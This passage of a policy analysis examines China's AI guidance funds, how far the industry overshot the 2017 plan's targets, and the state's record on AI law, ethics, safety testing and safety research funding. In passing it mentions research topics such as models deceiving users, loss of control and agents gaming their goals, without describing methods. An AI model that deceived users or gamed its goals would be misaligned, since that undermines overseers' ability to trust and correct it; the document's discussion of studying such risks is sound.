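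Cautious investment can still produce poor results. Auditors in Dalian examined 15 projects backed by a sub-fund of the city's guidance fund. Eleven had failed to meet expectations, and eight of those were in court by the time the fund withdrew.

Defenders of the funds usually compare them with older forms of industrial policy, in which officials owned companies outright or gave money to their favourites. Luong and colleagues thought guidance funds were very likely better, because investors with money at stake have some reason to choose well. The funds can also wait longer than most private investors, which helps companies whose products take years to develop. The Big Fund is the usual example of success. ChinaTalk's *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* credits its first phase with anchoring national champions such as the chipmaker SMIC and the memory maker YMTC. But The Wire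 China's *Are Government Stakes the Key to AI Sovereignty* acknowledges that the state's chip funds also suffered from corruption and waste.

The best evidence on AI companies in particular comes from Beraja and colleagues, who measured a company's performance by the number of software products it had made. At the time of investment, companies backed by private funds had produced about three times as much software as those backed by government funds. The government-backed companies then grew faster, increasing their output by around 500% by the end of 2023. This suggests that officials did not simply waste the money. But it is easier to grow quickly from a small base, and the private-backed companies still produced more software in total. The number of software products is also weak evidence of demand for them.

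The evidence on whether public money displaces private money, known as crowding out, is mixed. The government invested first in about 71% of the AI companies that received both. Private investors were more likely to follow when a government fund had chosen the company directly than when the money had come through another fund. Beraja and colleagues interpret this to mean that private investors treat the government's choice as a sign that a company fits official policy. It could also mean that investors value the company's political connections, or that they would have invested a year or two later anyway.

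A 2014 study cited by Luong and colleagues found that guidance funds did crowd out other investors in places with mature venture capital markets. The two findings are compatible because government funds are relatively more common in poorer provinces, where there are few private funds to displace. A new fund in Shanghai is therefore more likely to compete with private investors than one in a poor inland province. Beraja and colleagues left open whether the gains justify the cost.

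The central government seems to accept much of the criticism. In January 2025 guidelines, the General Office of the State Council (2025) told local governments not to create funds to lure companies from elsewhere or to set up several funds for the same industry. It restricted new funds by county governments and encouraged cities to drop rules that require funds to invest locally. It also asked officials to stop judging fund managers by the profit or loss of a single project or year, which might make managers more willing to take risks. In December, several ministries issued trial rules on where government funds may invest, also meant to prevent duplication and crowding out.

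### The industry passed its 2030 target in 2025

By official figures, the core AI industry has grown much faster than the State Council planned. Li Lecheng said in March 2026 that it was worth more than 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025. That is three times the 2025 target and already above the 2030 target.

The figures for 2020 are less certain. iiMedia Research's *2025年中国智能硬件市场发展状况与用户行为调查数据* puts the industry at 150 billion yuan in 2020 and forecasts 400 billion for 2025. Both figures are identical to the 2017 plan's targets, so the firm may simply have repeated them. Its earlier *2020年中国新基建时代人工智能产业发展报告* put the industry at just over 51 billion yuan in 2019, which would mean that it almost tripled in a year. iResearch's *2021年中国人工智能产业研究报告（Ⅳ）* (2022) estimated nearly 200 billion for 2021. China may well have met the 2020 target, but these estimates aren't enough to confirm it.

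Even the official total for 2025 is rough. In December the industry ministry put the size of the core AI industry above 1 trillion yuan, according to Xinhua's *China core AI industry scale exceeds 1 trillion yuan in 2025* (2025). A research institute under the same ministry expected more than 1.2 trillion, iChongqing's *China’s Core AI Industry To Top 1.2 Trillion Yuan In 2025* (2025) reported that month. Both figures can be true, but the 200 billion yuan difference is half the original target for the year.

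Local totals suggest that the definitions of the AI industry are generous. Beijing alone is aiming for an AI industry of more than 550 billion yuan in 2026, according to the municipal government's *Beijing Strives to Grow AI Industry Scale to over 550 Billion Yuan* (2026). That is nearly half of the national figure for the year before. Such a large share is possible because Beijing is China's main centre for AI, but the city may also count businesses that the ministry leaves out of the "core" industry.

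A generous definition probably doesn't explain the whole overshoot, because Chinese AI companies have grown enormously. It is hard to say how much of that growth the plan caused. The technology giants were investing heavily before 2017, and global demand for AI rose sharply after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so a large Chinese industry would probably have developed without a target. The 2017 plan also gave little prominence to the language technology behind ChatGPT.

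## The plan's promises on law, ethics and safety, and the money behind them

The State Council set a milestone for law and ethics at each step of the 2017 plan, alongside numerical targets for industry. The law and ethics milestones have no numbers, so it is harder to tell whether China has met them.

### What the State Council promised

Under the plan, China was to have its first ethical norms, policies and regulations for AI in some areas by 2020. By 2025, it was to have an initial system of AI laws and norms, and the ability to assess and control AI *anquan* (safety or security). By 2030, the system of laws and norms should be "more comprehensive", in DigiChina's translation. The 2025 milestone is the most demanding because it requires a working capability as well as documents.

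The plan's fifth chapter lists the research needed on AI law, ethics and safety. Legal scholars were to work out who bears civil and criminal responsibility when an AI system causes harm. Safety rules for self-driving cars and service robots had priority because those uses were relatively advanced. Researchers were also to study the ethics of AI behaviour, design a framework for ethical judgement, and draft a code of conduct for people who develop AI products. The State Council also wanted assessments of AI's possible harms, emergency plans, systematic testing methods and a test platform that many fields could share.

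In its 2017 plan, the State Council called for more study of "robot alienation" as a common international problem. The phrase seems to mean robots turning against human purposes. But the heading of the plan's legal section refers to laws and norms that "promote the development of AI".

### What China did by each date

| Step | Promise | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | First norms and rules in some areas | Governance principles (2019); ethical norms (2021) |
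| 2025 | Initial laws and norms; ability to assess and control safety | Generative AI measures (2023); safety governance framework (2024, revised 2025); AI clause in the revised Cybersecurity Law (2025) |
| 2030 | Fuller system | Ethics review measures (April 2026); safety governance framework 3.0 (September 2026); a general AI law still at the stage of expert drafts (October 2026) |

China met the first milestone in a modest way. In June 2019 an expert committee set up by the science ministry published eight principles, including fairness, privacy and controllability. The committee published ethical norms in September 2021, about nine months late, including the principle that people should be able to stop an AI system at any time. Neither document is legally binding.

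The generative AI measures, in force since August 2023, are binding. According to Lawfare, companies that offer generative AI services to the public have to document where their training data came from, pass tests covering 31 listed safety risks and file emergency plans for cases where a model produces forbidden output. The measures don't apply to models that a company develops but doesn't offer to the public in mainland China, which is a significant gap if a very capable model could be dangerous before its release.

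The AI clause in the Cybersecurity Law created no new legal requirements, according to *AI Safety in China #23*, a newsletter issue from Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that researches and promotes AI safety. The clause therefore matters less than its place in a national law suggests.

A general AI law has been under discussion for years. Two groups of legal scholars have been especially active, one at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and the other around the China University of Political Science and Law. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reported that both published proposals in spring 2026 covering extreme risks, including loss of control, but that it was unclear whether or when the state would pass such a law. Expert drafts were still on the agenda in mid-October, according to the contents list of Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*.

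Zhang Linghan, lead author of one of the drafts, denies that the effort has stalled. In essays summarised in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21*, Zhang argued that AI requires changes across the legal system, including to the road traffic law, and not just one new statute. That is a reasonable way to regulate a technology with so many uses. It also makes it almost impossible for China to miss the 2030 milestone, since any set of amendments could count as a "more comprehensive" system.

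For now, the government relies more on standards than on new laws. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, the internet regulator has not rushed to issue new binding laws since its generative AI rules, and relies instead on yearly updates to the safety governance framework. The framework comes from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, which set up a working group just for AI safety in March 2026. Zhou Bowen, who directs the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, chairs the group. Its vice-chairs come from bodies including the national cybersecurity emergency team and a research institute of the police ministry.

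Ethics rules have also become stricter. On 2 April 2026 the industry ministry and nine other institutions issued measures that require universities, research institutes and companies to set up AI ethics committees to review projects in advance, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. The universities, institutes and companies presumably have to pay for the committees themselves.

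### Can the state assess and control AI?

China has only partly fulfilled the plan's promise that it would be able to "assess and control" AI by 2025. It can control which chatbots reach the public, and it can test models. The most prominent state-backed tester is the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry.

CAICT started its AI safety benchmark in 2024 with tests of harmful content, resistance to attack and safety in applications. The results it published during 2025 covered only hallucinations and the security of coding models. In February 2026 it added a category for frontier risks, including deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. Concordia AI noted that the tests announced for the first half of the year covered only some of these new risks. CAICT therefore introduced its framework for assessing severe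 risks about six weeks after the plan's 2025 deadline, and had not yet begun testing for them regularly.

CAICT's priorities help explain the delay. In a report covered in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, CAICT gave loss of control "medium-low priority" because it judged the harm very severe but unlikely in the near term. It also observed that Chinese tests focus more than foreign ones on whether models comply with domestic laws, policies and values.

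### Safety topics in the grant programmes

Writing rules costs a government little compared with research, which requires salaries and computing time. There is much less evidence that the Chinese state has funded research on frontier AI safety, which addresses severe risks from the most capable general-purpose systems. Concordia AI earlier found that the state had made no major investment in AI safety research.

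The clearest exception is a dedicated programme on the safety and evaluation of generative AI, issued in December 2023 by the NSFC, the country's main funder of basic research. But NSFC grants are usually small. The 1,268 AI grants that Acharya and Arnold found for 2018 averaged about $93,000, or roughly 630,000 yuan. At that size, 20 projects would cost less than 13 million yuan.

The AI major project could fund more safety work, but none of the six tasks in its June 2026 call is mainly about safety. The closest is the task for tools that detect and repair scientific errors in AI output, which accounts for three of a possible 43 projects. This work is useful for reliability but has little to do with loss of control or weapons.

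The call has no published total, so any estimate of its safety funding is rough. The error-detection task would get 7% of the money if every project received the same amount, or 17% if every task did. If the call is as large as the 2022 one, which was 472 million yuan, the task would receive between 33 million and 79 million yuan over two years. This range depends on those assumptions and on counting error detection as safety. Under a stricter definition, little or none of the call's money goes to safety.

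The 2026 call's four-to-one matching rule may also put safety researchers at a disadvantage. A company might provide matching money for a drug-discovery agent it could later sell, but it has less reason to pay for research on whether AI systems deceive their users. The 2022 call, by contrast, required no matching money for basic theory.

### State-backed laboratories

The state probably spends more on safety through institutions than through grants with "safety" in the title. The most important example is Shanghai AI Laboratory, which co-authored roughly one in ten of the frontier safety papers that Concordia AI counted for its 2026 report, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). The lab's earlier work includes SALAD-Bench, a set of test questions on subjects such as biological and chemical harm, cyberattacks and psychological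 manipulation.

The Beijing AI Safety Institute is another. In early 2026, when the AI agent OpenClaw spread quickly in China and several agencies warned about its security, the institute published a tool for auditing the agent. This could reasonably count as either safety or security work.

The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, describes itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain, the United States and other countries, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). It claimed government backing, but government representatives had not yet publicly endorsed it when Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* was published. Its founding members include Tsinghua University, Peking University, Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT. These four institutions existed before the association, so its launch is evidence of coordination but not of new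 money.

### More papers, but not necessarily more money

Chinese researchers publish far more on frontier AI safety than they did in 2023. They averaged six papers a month between spring and autumn of that year and nearly 15 a month over the next half-year, according to Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024). The count reached about 36 in June 2025 and 57 in April 2026. Concordia AI listed 11 key research groups in 2024 and 28 in 2026, 20 of them at universities.

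The growth is too large to be due to chance, even though the last two figures are for single months and researchers often publish in bursts before conference deadlines. But it is weak evidence about state funding, because for the 2024 report Concordia AI counted papers with a substantial contribution from Chinese authors, regardless of who funded them. Its key groups that year included Microsoft's research laboratory in Asia and a ByteDance team whose relevant researchers were based in the United States. The count also left out safety research on smaller models, some of which the Chinese state may well have funded.

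The cost per paper also varies widely. A paper about tricking a chatbot can require little more than a doctoral student's stipend and some paid access to the model, while an experiment that requires training a large model can cost millions of yuan. Fifty papers of the first kind might cost less than one of the second.

Researchers outside established institutions seem to be much worse off. In a ChinaTalk essay on 5 October 2026, Nick Corvino argued that independent safety researchers in China have few full-time jobs, little philanthropy and "basically no money", EconoTimes reported.

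Private donations are unlikely to replace state money. Chinese charities received an estimated 151 billion yuan in donations in 2023, of which 14.6 billion went to scientific research of all kinds, and no separate figure exists for AI safety. To fund work in China, foreign non-profits must register an office there or file each temporary activity through a Chinese partner, whose bank account the money must pass through.

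Corvino's description is consistent with the rising paper count. Leading Chinese universities are public, so the state already pays much of the cost of the 20 university groups through salaries, buildings and general research grants. A professor with a secure post can start working on safety without applying for a safety grant, but someone trying to start an independent institute has no such support.

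### Why the safety share is unknown

China doesn't publish figures for AI safety spending or total AI spending, and both are needed to calculate safety's share. One study's estimates of total AI research spending for 2018 differ by a factor of four. Safety spending is even harder to find because Chinese public accounts have no budget line for it.

Searching grant titles for *anquan* would not solve this, because the word is so broad and the search would miss work on alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend) that doesn't use it in the title. Even careful reading would leave difficult choices. For example, the theoretical work in NSFC's programme on "explainable and generalizable" AI could help check whether a model is safe, but the programme also has other aims. Counting the whole programme as safety research would make the safety share look much larger, while excluding it would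 probably miss some relevant work.

Much of the cost of safety work also never appears in a project grant. A state laboratory pays its safety researchers from the same budget as its other staff, and the two groups share computers. CAICT's testers and the officials who review chatbot filings work on safety in some sense, but their salaries are not research spending. Companies also do safety work, some of it in response to regulation.

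An outsider could estimate rough limits on a laboratory's safety spending from its total budget, the share of its staff who work on safety, and the share of its computing time they use. The number of safety papers can't replace any of these figures. For instance, if a tenth of a laboratory's papers were about safety, its safety team might have used 1% of the computing time or 30%.

### Proposals for a minimum share

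Concordia AI reported that by May 2024 Chinese experts were publicly discussing a minimum level of funding for safety research. Zhang Ya-Qin, a Tsinghua University professor and former president of Baidu, has proposed 10%.

An international group of scientists, including Zhang and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, went further in a statement after meeting at Ditchley Park in England in October 2023. They called on leading AI developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, and on governments to fund academic and non-profit research on safety and governance in at least the same proportion.

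Either share, ten per cent or a third, would require a very large change. Acharya and Arnold estimate that civilian AI research received about 11.7 billion to 39 billion yuan in 2018. Ten per cent of that is 1.2 billion to 3.9 billion yuan a year, and a third is 3.9 billion to 13 billion. The AI major project's largest published call was for 870 million yuan over several years, across all its topics. Even 1.2 billion yuan would pay for nearly 1,900 NSFC grants of average size, more than all the AI grants found for 2018.

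The figures only indicate scale, since the 2018 estimate is old and very rough. A practical objection to spending that much is that China may not have enough qualified people to spend it well. A sudden quota would probably lead many institutes to relabel their cybersecurity or reliability projects as safety work, which would be easy because *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". A smaller programme with a clear definition of frontier safety might achieve more than a large quota without one.

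### Neglect, or regulation instead of grants

One plausible interpretation of this record is that the state has neglected safety research. The 2017 plan's promises on law, ethics and safety came with no money, and nine years later the plan's main research programme issued a call in which no task was mainly about safety. The Carnegie Endowment noted in 2025 that China had begun to discuss catastrophic risks more concretely but increasingly treated AI as a source of economic growth.

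Alternatively, the state may pursue safety mainly through regulation and standards, leaving companies to pay for much of it. More than 6,000 companies are on the government's list of approved AI providers, and an industry of consultants and testing firms now helps others get approved, according to ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety*. If each approved company had spent a hypothetical 100,000 yuan on compliance, the total would exceed 600 million yuan. That is more than the major project's whole 2021 call, and none of it would appear in a count of research grants.

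This second interpretation explains the low grant figures well for content control and data security, where companies mostly know what they have to do and the state can make them do it. It is less convincing for frontier safety, because a regulator can require companies to test for deception or loss of control, but the tests will be poor if nobody has worked out how to detect these things reliably. Companies will do some of that research themselves. Concordia AI has covered DeepSeek's efforts to stop its agents from gaming their goals and a new safety department at ByteDance. But companies have less reason to fund work that mostly benefits competitors and the public, which is the usual argument for public research funding.

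Regulation could still lead to more funding. The new TC260 group is drafting standards for AI agents, and at its first meeting Zhou called for anticipating frontier risks. Legal scholars at Tongji University have proposed a permanent centre to assess the risks of open-source models, and the centre would need staff and a budget. If officials require tests that don't yet exist, somebody will have to pay to develop them, and state laboratories such as Zhou's would be obvious candidates for the money.
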